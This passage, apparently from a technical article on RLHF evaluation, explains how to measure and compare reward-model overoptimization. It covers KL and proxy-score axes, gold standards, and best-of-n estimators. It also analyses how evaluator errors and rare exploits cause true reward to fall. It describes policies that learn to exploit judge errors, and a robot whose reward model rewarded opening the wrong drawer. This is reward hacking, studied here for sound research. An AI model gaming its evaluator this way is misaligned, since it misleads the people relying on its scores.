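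For agents that act over many steps, the choice of what to compare can matter more than the choice of divergence. Laidlaw and colleagues give the example of a simulated insulin controller whose proxy reward includes the cost of insulin. At each step the policy gave only slightly less insulin than the reference policy, but patients' glucose levels ended up far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore compare the situations the two policies reach as well as their actions. For a chatbot that gives a single response, the two comparisons are equivalent, but they can differ in long conversations or when a model uses tools.

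### Proxy score, and RL compared with best-of-n

Another way to measure optimization is by the rise in the proxy score, meaning the optimized policy's average score minus the reference policy's. This works for both RL and best-of-n.

Gao and colleagues compared RL with best-of-n using both KL divergence and proxy score as the measure of distance. Plotted against KL divergence, gold reward rose and declined much more gradually under RL. A researcher who didn't know that both methods had used the same reward models might conclude that the RL run had a hardened evaluator that delayed both the rise and the decline. Plotted against proxy score, the two methods looked much more alike. RL at first needed a larger rise in proxy score to reach the same gold reward, but its gold reward then peaked somewhat higher than that of best-of-n.

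Best-of-n and RL separate on the KL axis because they increase KL in different ways. Best-of-n selects among responses that the reference policy already produces, and Beirami and colleagues found that in their small examples it came close to the best possible win rate for a given divergence. RL changes the policy repeatedly, and some of those changes affect neither proxy nor gold reward. Gao and colleagues point out that such changes still add to the KL divergence, while a small, well-aimed change can alter behavior substantially and add little. They conclude that KL is suitable for comparing runs of one optimization method but not for comparing methods. The formula for best-of-n may also overstate its true divergence, in which case the difference between the methods is larger than the formula implies.

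The same problem can affect a comparison of two evaluators under one method. If the hardened evaluator rewards a new writing style, the change in style will add to the policy's KL, and true reward will peak at a higher KL even if the evaluator is no harder to exploit.

Proxy score avoids this problem but introduces another, since each evaluator has its own scale. If one evaluator's scores are half as spread out as another's, its curve is half as wide and its peak appears to come too early. Gao and colleagues gave their reward models a common zero and rescaled each one so that its score differences predicted held-out preference labels as well as possible. A comparison of hardened evaluators needs at least this much calibration. Even after rescaling, a point of proxy score may not mean the same thing for every evaluator, because some hardening methods deliberately lower the scores of doubtful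 responses, as an ensemble does when it uses its lowest member's score.

The win rate, which has no units, is the share of comparisons in which the evaluator scores the optimized policy's response above the reference policy's. It saturates under best-of-n, where it can't exceed n/(n + 1) and, when ties are rare, stays close to that limit for any evaluator. The limit is 98.5% at n = 64 and 99.9% at n = 1,000, which leaves almost no room to show the part of the curve where overoptimization occurs.

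### What a KL penalty changes

The KL penalty in Gao's experiment acted like early stopping and did not change the evaluator, but its apparent effect depends on what gold reward is plotted against. The penalty looks helpful against training steps and makes no difference against KL divergence. Against proxy score, it seems to delay the decline, because at any given KL the penalized policy had the same gold reward but a higher proxy score.

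Gao and colleagues caution that the early-stopping result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters (settings chosen before training), and they mostly used PPO's defaults. PPO limits how far each update can move the policy from its recent version, which indirectly slows its movement away from the starting point. In an exception to the result, this limit seemed to cause less overoptimization in their runs than an explicit KL penalty, and they didn't know why.

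Later evidence partly supports this. When Coste and colleagues optimized against single reward models trained on noisy labels, a penalty strong enough to eliminate overoptimization also reduced performance considerably. Early stopping would have the same effect if it came before the peak. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) likewise describes the penalty as slowing training without necessarily improving performance, and cites recent projects that dropped it for tasks with rule-based rewards.

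But Ackermann and colleagues also found a restraint that did better. Their method penalizes the size of the gradient, which sets the direction and strength of the next update, and this steers the policy away from narrow spikes in the proxy reward. In one experiment, they trained a small model on school mathematics, with another language model as the judge. Without regularization, true reward collapsed as the policy learned to exploit the judge's errors. The gradient penalty prevented the collapse and produced a better final policy. The judge was the same in both runs, so a change to the optimizer alone can raise true reward and remove a decline. A study that changes the optimizer and the evaluator together can't attribute such a gain to hardening.

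Gao's caveat about settings also looks well founded, because a "KL penalty" can be implemented in several ways. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron et al., 2025) compared some of them when training 7- and 8-billion-parameter models on math problems. Subtracting the plain log-ratio from the reward, as the penalty's definition requires, gave stable training. Putting the log-ratio directly into the loss function applied no real penalty, because the expected gradient of that term is zero, and some runs became unstable. With another common estimator, training collapsed when the estimator was in the reward and stayed stable when it was in the loss. The versions with correct gradients produced better models, both on math and on science questions outside the training task.

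Amini and colleagues found that the estimator can also affect the trade-off between reward and KL. They trained 18 models with the plain log-ratio and 18 with their less noisy estimator. Of the models that no other model beat on both reward and KL, 76% were trained with the less noisy estimator. Neither this study nor Shah's shows whether a better-implemented penalty would raise gold reward at a given KL when the evaluator is exploitable, because Amini's reward was the score that the models were optimizing and Shah's rewards came from exact answer checks. The two studies do show that Gao's result may not hold for every implementation of the KL penalty. In a test of hardening, the safest choice is to set the penalty to zero, as Gao and colleagues did in all their other RL experiments, or at least to keep its form and effective strength the same for both evaluators.

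### Plotting at least three axes

Researchers comparing evaluators should plot gold reward against at least training steps (or n), KL divergence, and calibrated proxy score. For best-of-n, the KL axis adds information only if they estimate the actual divergence, because the standard formula depends only on n.

If the curves differ when plotted against training steps but coincide when plotted against KL, one run optimized more slowly, and the difference is not evidence of a better evaluator. The slower run may have covered only the rising part of the curve, so researchers should continue it until its KL is well past the baseline's peak before they conclude that the curves coincide. If the curves differ when plotted against KL but coincide when plotted against proxy score, one policy probably accumulated more KL from changes that did not affect its evaluator's score. A peak that comes later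 on all three axes but is no higher is much stronger evidence than either of these patterns that hardening has made the evaluator slower to exploit without improving the best attainable policy.

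## Designing the test and reading the result

A test of hardening needs two overoptimization curves, one for the ordinary evaluator and one for the hardened one, with gold reward measured past both peaks. The test can fail even when both evaluators work well, because the gold standard may share their errors, the optimizer may run more slowly against one of them, or the run may stop before gold reward has peaked on both curves.

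### Choosing and checking the gold standard

A gold standard doesn't have to be perfect, but it should usually be right where the proxy is wrong. Size alone doesn't guarantee this.

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained a language model five times at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and fine-tuned each copy into five reward models per task. The 25 reward models for a given size and task were almost equally accurate on held-out comparisons, but their scores diverged on the outputs that optimization selects. When one of them was used to pick the best of n responses, models from other pretraining runs scored the chosen responses clearly lower than models from the same run did. A gold model from the proxy's own pretraining run will therefore tend to score the policy too high.

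Shared preference data can have a similar effect. Eisenstein's main gold standard was a larger reward model trained on the same comparisons as the proxies. The researchers also asked PaLM-2-Large, a general language model not trained on those comparisons, which of two responses was better. After RL, PaLM-2-Large's judgments showed more reward hacking than the larger reward model's scores did. Even PaLM-2-Large wasn't fully independent, because the policy in the dialogue task was a small PaLM 2 model.

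It is worth scoring every point on both curves with a second gold standard of a different origin. If both standards show a higher peak, a shared error is less likely to explain it. If only the standard more closely related to the proxy shows a higher peak, the hardened evaluator may just have come to share more of that standard's mistakes.

People should check a sample too, and they should check the far end of the curve, where an automatic gold standard is least reliable. Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021), in *WebGPT*, a study of a model that answers questions by browsing the web, used a reward model trained on a separate share of the data as their gold standard. It predicted human preferences well up to n = 64. They expected it to be too optimistic at large n, because optimization would eventually exploit its errors as well. (A policy trained with RL can also learn to fool a gold judge.)

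The most useful human check is a blind comparison between the best policy from each evaluator. With 400 independent comparisons, a 55% win rate is two standard errors above 50%. Annotators often disagree, which pulls the win rate toward 50%, so detecting a modest real improvement may take many more comparisons. Where answers can be checked exactly, as in arithmetic or code with complete tests, exact checks are better than people or a learned model.

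A single gold score can also miss a specific harm. In *CRITICHACK*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, using a reward model that scores camera images. The success rate rose by 10.2 percentage points, but the share of attempts in which the robot failed and opened the wrong drawer rose by 10.9 points. Both increases came from a drop in other failures, such as attempts that opened nothing. A gold standard that recorded only success would have shown steady improvement. If a developer hardens an evaluator against a particular exploit, the test should count that exploit separately.

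Finally, the gold scores need a common scale. A reward model's scores have an arbitrary zero point that can differ from prompt to prompt, so researchers should subtract the reference policy's average gold reward on each prompt. Aouad and colleagues then divide every gain by one fixed standard deviation of gold reward. The divisor must be the same for both evaluators. If each run's gains were divided by that run's own standard deviation, a policy whose outputs had become more uniform would appear to have gained more.

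### What to hold fixed

The test should use the same reference policy, prompts, sampling settings and optimizer for both evaluators, and none of the prompts should appear in the evaluators' training data. For best-of-n, both evaluators should score the same pool of responses. Sharing prompts and responses makes the test fairer and reduces the number of prompts it needs. If the gold rewards of the responses the two evaluators select have equal variance and a correlation of 0.8 across prompts, comparing them prompt by prompt is as precise as using two separate samples, each with five times as many prompts.

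For a fair comparison, the unhardened evaluator needs as many new gold labels as the hardened one. Suppose a researcher hardens a reward model by adding 10,000 adversarial responses labeled by the gold model. The extra labels might have improved it whatever the responses were, so the baseline should get 10,000 extra labels on ordinary responses. Giving the baseline more training steps on the old data isn't a substitute, because Gao and colleagues found that four passes over a small set of comparisons gave no higher gold reward than one pass, while four times as much new data helped substantially.

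The test also needs a run that optimizes the gold standard directly. This run measures the headroom, meaning how much gold reward the policy and optimizer could gain with an error-free proxy. With best-of-n, this run needs no extra sampling or scoring, because the researcher already has gold scores for the whole pool and can use them to pick the winners.

In the three-response example, the reference policy's average quality is 0.743 and the best possible is 0.9, which leaves headroom of 0.157. The original evaluator reaches 64% of that headroom at its peak, and the evaluator that catches nine out of ten Cs reaches 94%. If the original had already reached 98%, hardening could not have raised the peak much, and we would learn little about the hardening method from finding equal peaks.

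In every comparison, Luo and colleagues included a run trained on the true reward, which was the simulator's own record of task completion. This training raised success by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.6, well within the margin of error. They also hardened the reward model by scoring each attempt on images with the other drawers put back in their original positions, so that opening the wrong one earned nothing. Success then rose by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures by 1.9, almost the same as with the true reward. Within the budget of 40 training iterations, hardening left little measurable room for improvement. But the main comparison used only that budget, so it doesn't show where either curve peaks.

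If the gold model is learned, the policy in the headroom run will exploit the gold model's errors too, so part of the headroom may not be real. Scoring this run with the second gold standard gives a rough idea of how much.

### Tracing the curve with a pool of responses

Best-of-n on a fixed pool of responses takes the least compute to trace a curve. Simulating it directly is wasteful, because each trial at n = 1,000 uses up 1,000 responses and gives only one gold reward. Nakano and colleagues instead describe an estimator that averages over every possible subset of n responses from the pool.

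Draw N responses to a prompt and sort them by proxy score, from lowest to highest. Let Gᵢ be the gold reward of the response in position i. The estimate for best-of-n is

Σ Gᵢ × C(i − 1, n − 1) / C(N, n), summed from i = n to N,

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The response in position i wins a subset of size n exactly when the other n − 1 members come from the i − 1 responses below it. There are C(i − 1, n − 1) such subsets out of C(N, n) in total, so the fraction is the response's chance of winning. The estimator is unbiased, meaning that its average over many pools equals the true expected gold reward of best-of-n.

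Suppose four responses, ordered from lowest to highest proxy score, have gold rewards of 0.2, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.4. For n = 2 there are six pairs, and the response with the higher proxy score is selected from each. The four responses are selected zero, one, two and three times respectively, so the estimated gold reward is (0.5 + 2 × 0.9 + 3 × 0.4)/6, or 0.58. The estimates for n = 1, 3 and 4 are 0.50, 0.53 and 0.40, so even four responses can produce a rise and a fall. If the evaluator gives tied scores, as a pass/fail verifier does, the order within each tie should be random.

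The estimates become less reliable as n approaches N. When n is well below N, each estimate rests mainly on about 2N/n responses per prompt. With a pool of 8,192, that is 256 responses at n = 64 but only about 16 at n = 1,000. At n = 8,192, only the response with the highest proxy score counts, so with Aouad's 128 prompts, the last point on each curve averages 128 gold rewards. If those rewards have a standard deviation of 1 across prompts, the standard error is 0.09. When n is close to N, adding prompts helps more than slightly enlarging the pool.

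Exponential tilting gets a second curve from the same pool. Each of the S responses receives a weight proportional to e^(t × proxy score), and the weighted average of their gold rewards gives one point on the curve. At t = 0 all the weights are equal, as under the reference policy, and raising t moves weight toward the responses that the evaluator prefers. If wᵢ is the weight of response i after scaling the weights to sum to 1, the KL divergence on the pool is

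Σ wᵢ ln(S × wᵢ).

In the four-response example, suppose t is 0.69 and the proxy scores are 1, 2, 3 and 4. Each step up the ranking then doubles the weight, so the weights are 1/15, 2/15, 4/15 and 8/15. The gold reward is 0.53 and the KL divergence is 0.25 nats.

Tilting has two advantages over best-of-n. Its KL divergence depends on the evaluator's scores as well as n, so evaluators can differ on the distance axis. It also gives the highest possible average proxy score at each KL divergence, so it can stand in for RL. Aouad and colleagues found nearly the same relationship between peak gold reward and the amount of preference data with tilting as with best-of-n.

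Neither method can test responses outside the pool. The KL divergence of a tilted pool of S responses can't exceed ln S, which is 9.0 nats for 8,192 responses, and nearly all the weight falls on a handful of responses well before that limit. The pool will almost certainly lack an exploit that the reference policy would produce once in a billion responses. Pool methods are good for screening evaluators and measuring the early part of the curve, but a claim about the tail usually needs real training.

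### Training paths and converged policies

RL can produce a curve in two ways. The simpler, used by Coste and colleagues, is to save the policy at intervals during one run and measure each saved copy, which gives a training path. Eisenstein and colleagues instead ran RL many times with different KL penalties, trained each policy roughly to convergence, and plotted only the final policies. Weaker penalties let the policy move further from the reference policy, so the final policies trace a converged frontier.

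Eisenstein justifies the extra compute on the grounds that a policy partway through training may earn less reward than a different policy at the same KL divergence, which longer training would find. A training path therefore reflects both the evaluator and the optimizer. If a hardened evaluator makes the policy accumulate more KL divergence before its reward improves, the path will look like a delay even if the converged frontier is the same as the baseline's.

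The policy that earns more proxy reward at a given distance doesn't necessarily earn more gold reward. In Gao's runs with a KL penalty it didn't, so the path and the frontier apparently had the same gold reward at a given distance. With an exploitable evaluator, the converged policy could even earn less gold reward than the one on the path, because it has had time to find the exploits available at that distance.

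At small distances, checking a trained policy against a tilted pool takes little compute. If tilting to 3 nats raises the proxy score by 2 points and a trained policy at 3 nats has gained only 1.2, much of the policy's movement hasn't raised the proxy score. Comparing training paths is reasonable when this shortfall is similar for both evaluators, but when it is much larger for one of them, only converged policies give a fair comparison.

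Eisenstein and colleagues trained for a fixed number of steps chosen in advance, so the points on their frontier had only approximately converged. Doubling the steps at a few penalty strengths would show whether the points still move. Because a penalty's effective strength depends on the spread of the evaluator's scores, researchers should compare evaluators at matched distances, even if the penalties differ.

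The relevant curve depends on the claim being tested. A developer who will train once and stop early needs the path. Testing whether one evaluator is inherently harder to exploit requires comparing frontiers.

### Going past the peak

The early slopes of the curves give a rough estimate of how far to run the optimization. If the hardened best-of-n curve initially rises half as steeply as the baseline, a pure delay would put its peak at twice the baseline's d*. The run has to continue well past that distance because gold reward changes slowly near a peak. At 1.5 times a curve's own d*, gold reward is 25% below its peak under the best-of-n formula but only 11% below under the RL formula. At twice d*, the RL drop reaches 39%, which is much easier to distinguish from noise.

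A slow start doesn't show that a hardened evaluator only delays the decline in true reward. When Khatri and colleagues let a model write up to about 32,000 tokens per answer instead of 14,000, it improved more slowly at first but ended higher. A hardened evaluator could have the same effect, for example if it withholds reward from easy tricks that bring quick early gains.

Researchers should also retune the optimizer for the hardened evaluator. Developers usually choose the learning rate, the limit on each update and the reward scaling using the ordinary evaluator, and those settings may make the policy learn too slowly to exploit the hardened one. Both evaluators should get the same number of tuning runs.

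The best setting depends on the feature being measured. For the ceiling, it is the one that reaches the highest gold reward, chosen using separate prompts from those used for the final result. For the tail, it is the one that pushes the proxy score highest, since the evaluator has to withstand that optimization pressure.

Optimizing harder can also make training unstable, which causes a different kind of decline. In Khatri's experiments, the starting recipe became unstable after about 3,500 GPU-hours, when more than 10% of answers were being cut off at the length limit. A policy that is breaking down usually loses proxy score as well as gold reward, which distinguishes this decline from overoptimization. The run trained on the gold standard also helps identify instability, especially if a second gold standard is used to score it. If its policy deteriorates at about the same step as those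 in the other runs, the optimizer is probably the cause.

### Fitting the ceiling and the peak location

The curve formulas are simplest to fit when written in terms of H and d*. The height of the peak, H, is much easier to estimate than its location, d*. Under the best-of-n formula, true reward is at least 96% of H at every distance within 20% of d*. If the peak is at d = 2, that range runs from about 34 samples to about 860. A study can therefore estimate H well while leaving it very uncertain how much hardening delayed the peak.

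Taking the highest measured point as the ceiling, as Aouad and colleagues do, requires no assumption about the curve's shape, but it biases the estimate upward because noise has usually raised the highest of several noisy points. The bias may well be larger for a delayed curve, which stays near its peak over a wider range and reaches it where the measurements are noisier. A pure delay could then look like a small rise in the ceiling. Splitting the prompts solves this, with one half used to find the distance where gold reward peaks and the other half used to measure gold reward at that distance.

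The intervals on H and d* have to account for variation across training runs and evaluators as well as prompts. Another training run would give a different policy. Retraining the evaluator from a new seed would give a different proxy, which could have different exploits even if its accuracy on ordinary outputs were similar, as Eisenstein's 25 models show. The usual method is a bootstrap, which resamples the data at random many times and repeats the whole fit each time. Luo and colleagues resample both training runs and test episodes. A study of hardening should also resample evaluators, and it should count how often the fitted peak lands beyond the last measured distance, because if that happens often, the study hasn't located the peak.

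The number of runs limits how small a p-value an exact permutation test can give. Luo and colleagues used this test to compare five runs on the learned reward with five on the true reward. It counts how many ways of dividing the ten runs into two equal groups give a difference at least as large as the one observed. There are 252 possible divisions, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/252, or 0.008, which is what they found. With three runs on each side there are only 20 divisions, and the p-value can't go below 0.1 however large the effect is. Reaching 0.05 takes at least four runs on each side.

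Khatri et al.'s method for separating a ceiling from the speed of reaching it suits this test well. The researchers tried a grid of values for the ceiling A and the midpoint C_mid, and found the best-fitting steepness B for each pair. Across three repeats of the same recipe, A varied by at most 0.015, so they treated differences below 0.02 as noise. When two methods' ceilings were that close, they refitted both with the average ceiling and then compared efficiency.

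For hardened evaluators, the equivalent is to fit both curves twice, first with a shared ceiling H and separate peak locations, then with separate values of H as well. If separate ceilings hardly improve the fit, a pure delay remains plausible. To establish a pure delay, researchers should decide in advance the largest difference in H they would consider unimportant, perhaps 5% of the headroom, and check that the whole interval for the difference lies within that margin. An interval from −0.2 to 0.3 includes zero but is also compatible with a large improvement.

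Choosing the formula is harder than fitting it. For their longest run, Khatri and colleagues fitted a power law to the data between 1,500 and 50,000 GPU-hours. It predicted an eventual pass rate of 100%, but the run leveled off near 65%. Starting the fit at 5,000 GPU-hours changed the prediction to 74%, while their S-shaped formula gave 64.5% from either starting point. An estimated ceiling that changes as much as the power law's did when the fitting range changes shouldn't be trusted, though a stable estimate can still be wrong.

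A close fit is weak evidence that a formula is right. In one of Aouad's comparisons, the formula predicted by theory explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold reward and a rival formula explained 99.0%, a difference that wasn't statistically significant.

The better check is to fit part of the data, write down the prediction, and then extend the run. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, formulas with and without a plateau fitted two training runs about equally well up to step 200. When the researchers extended both runs to step 350, the run trained only on mathematics followed the formula without a plateau more closely, while the run trained on mathematics and code leveled off.

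### A test that stops too early

The same ambiguity can reverse the verdict on a hardened evaluator. Suppose the baseline is again d(1 − 0.25d), with a ceiling of 1, and the hardened evaluator follows one of these two curves:

- Declining: G = d(0.5 − 0.0625d)
- Saturating: G = 1.4(1 − e^(−0.375d))

The declining curve comes from the pace-only evaluator in the earlier three-way comparison, and that evaluator's ceiling is also 1. The saturating curve levels off at 1.4 and never declines, which is about the best outcome a developer could hope for.

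| d | n, roughly | Declining | Saturating | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0.438 | 0.438 | 0.000 |
| 2 | 150 | 0.750 | 0.739 | 0.011 |
| 2.9 | 12,500 | 0.924 | 0.928 | 0.004 |
| 4 | 24 million | 1.000 | 1.088 | 0.088 |
| 6 | 12 quadrillion | 0.750 | 1.252 | 0.502 |

The curves are never more than 0.012 apart up to d = 2.9, the limit of Coste's 12,500 samples. If gold reward varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 1, a test with 1,000 prompts has a standard error of about 0.03 at each point, nearly three times the largest gap. The test would need about 30,000 prompts for that gap to be twice the standard error. Even then, it would show only that these two exact curves differ. The two formulas could match more closely if their constants were free to adjust.

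Fitting the best-of-n formula to data from either curve would give a ceiling near 1, possibly with a narrow interval, but that interval would be misleading because it assumes the formula is right. The report should say that the ceiling could be anywhere from about 1.0 to at least 1.4, depending on the formula, and that the highest gold reward observed is 0.92 or 0.93. Since this is below the baseline's ceiling of 1, the test hasn't shown any improvement in the best attainable policy, even though gold reward with the hardened evaluator is well above the baseline's 0.80 at the last point.

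Increasing the distance makes the gap detectable much faster than adding prompts does. At d = 5 the gap is 0.25, about eight standard errors with the original 1,000 prompts. Best-of-n can't reach that distance, so the researcher has to switch to RL. The researcher also has to rerun the baseline with RL, because RL and best-of-n give different curves.

In Coste's study, the researchers saw no overoptimization with best-of-n when they used either of two cautious ways of combining an ensemble's scores. With PPO and no KL penalty, the same two methods reduced overoptimization but didn't eliminate it. The change of optimizer may explain part of the difference, but the best-of-n result alone couldn't have shown that the methods had eliminated the decline.

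### From pattern to verdict

The verdicts below assume that both evaluators had equal tuning and that "higher" or "equal" refers to the margin chosen in advance.

| Observed pattern | Verdict | Further run that would overturn it |
|---|---|---|
| Hardened curve clearly exceeds the baseline's observed peak | Higher ceiling, even if the new peak is unknown | A longer or better-tuned baseline run reaches the same height, or the second gold standard shows no gain |
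| Both peaks observed and equal; curves match after stretching the distance axis | Pace-only change | Retuning, or training to convergence, lifts the hardened peak above the baseline's |
| Both peaks observed; hardened peak higher, then a decline | Higher ceiling, with overoptimization still present | The second gold standard or human judges find equal peaks |
| Peaks equal; hardened curve stays level while its proxy score and KL divergence keep rising | Decline removed over the distance tested, ceiling unchanged | A longer run or a stronger optimizer brings the decline back |
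| Hardened curve still rising when the run ends, but below the baseline's peak | None: a delay and a higher ceiling are both possible | Continuing well past the peak that a pure delay predicts would settle it |
| Gold reward, proxy score and KL divergence all level off | None: the optimizer has stalled | A weaker penalty or higher learning rate gets the policy moving again and exposes the tail |
| Gold reward and proxy score fall together | Probably unstable training, not overoptimization | A stable run in which gold reward falls while the proxy score rises |
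| Hardened peak observed and lower than the baseline's | Hardening has reduced the best attainable reward | Retuning against the hardened evaluator recovers the lost height |
| Gold reward rises, but so does a particular exploit | Higher average reward, with that exploit still rewarded | Repeated runs, or a run on the gold standard, show the same rise in the exploit |

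## Which evaluator errors delay the decline and which limit the gain

True reward can keep climbing under one evaluator and collapse under another, even if both misjudge the same share of ordinary outputs. The result depends mostly on whether the errors put bad outputs at the very top of the proxy ranking, and whether the policy can learn to produce those outputs.

### Independent noise and constant offsets

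In the mildest case, the proxy score is the true reward plus random noise that has nothing to do with quality. Gao and colleagues prove that if both are normally distributed, then among outputs with a given proxy score

average true reward = overall average + (proxy score − average proxy score) × V/(V + N),

where V is the variance of true reward and N is the variance of the noise. A fixed share of any rise in proxy score is therefore real. The share is a half if the noise varies as much as the true reward, and 80% if the noise has half the standard deviation. It is the same for one-in-a-million scores as for ordinary ones, so gold reward never falls.

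A less noisy evaluator gives more gain per nat. With an ideal optimizer, true reward rises linearly in d, with a slope of 1.41r standard deviations, where r is the correlation between proxy and true reward. Gaining two standard deviations takes 4 nats with the noisier of these two evaluators and 2.5 nats with the other. Best-of-n needs about 260 samples with the noisier evaluator and about 50 with the other. Stretching a straight line along the distance axis is the same as lowering its slope, so for this kind of error a change of pace is indistinguishable from a change in gain, and there is no peak to compare.

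Gao et al. interpret noise as only lowering the α term in their formulas. But their curves did fall, so their reward models must have made other errors too. Gao et al. attribute the fall, which the β term represents, mostly to outputs unlike any in the training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, a reward model may learn to favor length without limit.

A constant offset does no harm because it leaves the ranking of outputs unchanged. The offset can differ from prompt to prompt, provided the optimizer compares only responses to the same prompt. A bonus that goes to only some responses can do harm, because the policy can produce more of the responses that get it.

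### When extreme scores are mostly error

With normally distributed noise, an extremely high score usually means that quality and noise were both high. If the noise is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of large errors falls more slowly than any exponential, an extreme score most likely comes from an enormous error on an output of ordinary quality.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if a developer keeps only outputs that score above a threshold, the average true reward of those outputs returns to the reference policy's level as the threshold rises without limit. The proof assumes that the evaluator's error is independent of true reward and subexponential (slightly stronger than heavy-tailed), and that true reward has a sufficiently lighter tail than the error.

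If the evaluator's error is independent of quality, selecting outputs that score above a threshold also can't do worse on average than the reference policy, because a better output is always more likely to pass. The same holds for best-of-n. So if a best-of-n curve falls below its starting level, the evaluator's errors favor worse outputs, as in the three-response example.

A KL penalty gives little protection against heavy tails. Suppose the chance of a score above t is 1/t³. A policy could raise its chance of scoring above 1,000 from one in a billion to one in a thousand. This would raise its average proxy score by about 1.5 points and add only 0.013 nats of KL divergence, with 99.9% of its behavior unchanged. With a threshold of a million, a similar change would add the same 1.5 points for about 0.00003 nats. Kwa and colleagues prove that, for any heavy-tailed score, a policy can have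 an enormous proxy score and a negligible KL divergence with no gain in true reward. They don't expect RL to settle on such a policy in the usual setup, where both the score and the KL divergence are more likely to grow large.

If the error is independent and light-tailed and true reward has no upper limit, the opposite happens, and true reward grows without limit as the penalty weakens.

Bounding the proxy score prevents the low-KL policies in the example, but it doesn't necessarily help best-of-n. Squeezing the scores through a smooth curve leaves their order unchanged, so best-of-n picks the same outputs and true reward still returns to its starting level. A hard cap does help, because all outputs that reach it tie and true reward levels off at their average. That removes most of the decline without improving the best attainable policy. Kwa and colleagues also warn against bounding a reward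 that is truly heavy-tailed, such as a trading agent's profit, since the agent would ignore huge gains and losses.

Real reward models may not have this problem. Kwa and colleagues examined two, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, and the scores looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. The best one scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33. The reference model was so unlikely to generate this sequence that producing it 1% of the time would add 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average score by about 0.02.

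Light-tailed independent errors shouldn't cause the decline that Gao and colleagues saw. Kwa and colleagues think the errors probably depend on quality, and their counterexample shows how little dependence is needed. True reward is normal with a standard deviation of 1. Outputs with true reward between −1 and 1 get random noise with a standard deviation of 2, and the evaluator scores all other outputs exactly. The evaluator is unbiased at every level of quality and has light-tailed errors, but a very high score nearly always belongs to a middling output with a large positive error. As the score threshold rises, the average true reward of the selected outputs tends to 1. (The paper gives the limit as 0, but outputs near the upper edge of the noisy band dominate because they need the smallest errors to pass the threshold.) With a perfect evaluator, true reward would rise without limit, so these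 errors limit the gain however much optimization the developer applies.

### The top of the proxy ranking

Khalaf and colleagues describe four ways true reward can change as the number of samples in best-of-n grows, depending on how true reward varies with proxy score. If true reward increases with proxy score among the lowest-scoring outputs but decreases among the highest, it rises and then falls as the number of samples grows. If it increases at both ends, more sampling always helps, and if it decreases at both ends, more sampling always hurts. If it decreases at the bottom and increases at the top, true reward falls first and recovers later.

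The top end of the ranking is what matters for overoptimization, because best-of-n increasingly selects from there as n grows. The bottom end is a less reliable guide, because even a single random draw samples the whole ranking. If true reward rises over the lowest tenth of the ranking and then falls, best-of-n already lowers true reward at n = 2.

Khalaf and colleagues also state, too strongly, that the curve can change direction at most once for any bounded true reward. Suppose the only good outputs are those between the 50th and 90th percentiles of proxy score and those above the 99.99th. The share of good outputs then rises to 60% at n = 3, falls to about 1% at n = 50 and climbs to 63% by n = 10,000. The claim holds if true reward changes direction at most once as proxy score increases. Otherwise, a fall in gold reward doesn't rule out a later recovery.

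One experiment used a proxy that was identical to the true reward except among the highest-scoring outputs, where higher proxy scores meant lower true reward. True reward still peaked and then declined. With the reversal confined to the top 5% of 60,000 responses, the proxy would have looked nearly perfect on a random sample of outputs, yet a carefully tuned softer form of selection beat ordinary best-of-n by about 10% from roughly n = 50 onward.

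### Rare exploits

A simple model separates how common an exploit is from how highly it scores. Honest outputs have normally distributed quality with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the evaluator ranks them correctly. A share e of the reference policy's outputs are exploits, which outscore every honest output but have a true reward of 0. Best-of-n then has an expected gold reward of

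G(n) = (1 − e)ⁿ × m(n),

where m(n) is the expected maximum of n draws from the normal distribution. The first factor is the chance that no exploit turns up, since a single one wins.

With one exploit in 1,000 outputs, gold reward peaks at about 2.3 near n = 130. If hardening removes nine-tenths of the exploits, leaving one in 10,000, the peak moves to about n = 900 and rises to 2.9, because best-of-n can search further among honest outputs before an exploit appears. On the d axis, the peak is about 22% further out and 28% higher. Hardening therefore raises the peak as well as delaying the decline, but it doesn't prevent the decline, and at n = 100,000 gold reward is practically zero with either evaluator.

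The other way to harden the evaluator is to lower the score of exploits while leaving them as common as before. In the last two columns of the table, exploits score the same as an honest output of quality 4 or quality 2.

| n | 1 in 1,000, always wins | 1 in 10,000, always wins | 1 in 1,000, scores like quality 4 | 1 in 1,000, scores like quality 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
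| 100 | 2.3 | 2.5 | 2.3 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 1.2 | 2.9 | 1.3 | 3.2 |
| 10,000 | 0.0 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 3.9 |
| 100,000 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 4.2 | 4.4 |

An exploit that scores like an honest output of quality 2 does almost no harm. About one honest output in 44 beats it, so a better honest output is nearly always available by the time exploits are likely to appear. With an exploit that scores like an honest output of quality 4, gold reward falls to about 0.5 near n = 3,000, then recovers once the pool is large enough to contain honest outputs better than 4, which are about one in 32,000. An experiment that stopped at n = 3,000 would show no benefit from this kind of hardening, even though the hardening eventually raises the best attainable reward far more than making exploits ten times rarer does.

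Making exploits rare protects even less against RL. A policy that produces only exploits is ln(1/e) nats from the reference policy, where e is the fraction of the reference policy's outputs that are exploits. That distance is 6.9 nats for the original evaluator and 9.2 nats for the one with a tenth as many exploits. If some honest outputs score higher than the exploits, RL can reach a higher score by moving toward those outputs instead.

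### Random errors in a pass/fail verifier

So far each output has had one fixed score, but some evaluators make errors that change from one call to the next, as a language-model judge can when it samples its answer. Best-of-n is vulnerable to these errors too, because it keeps whichever output happened to score highest. RL is much less vulnerable, because a policy can't learn to trigger random errors. It trains on many outputs of each kind and gradually favors the kinds with the highest average score.

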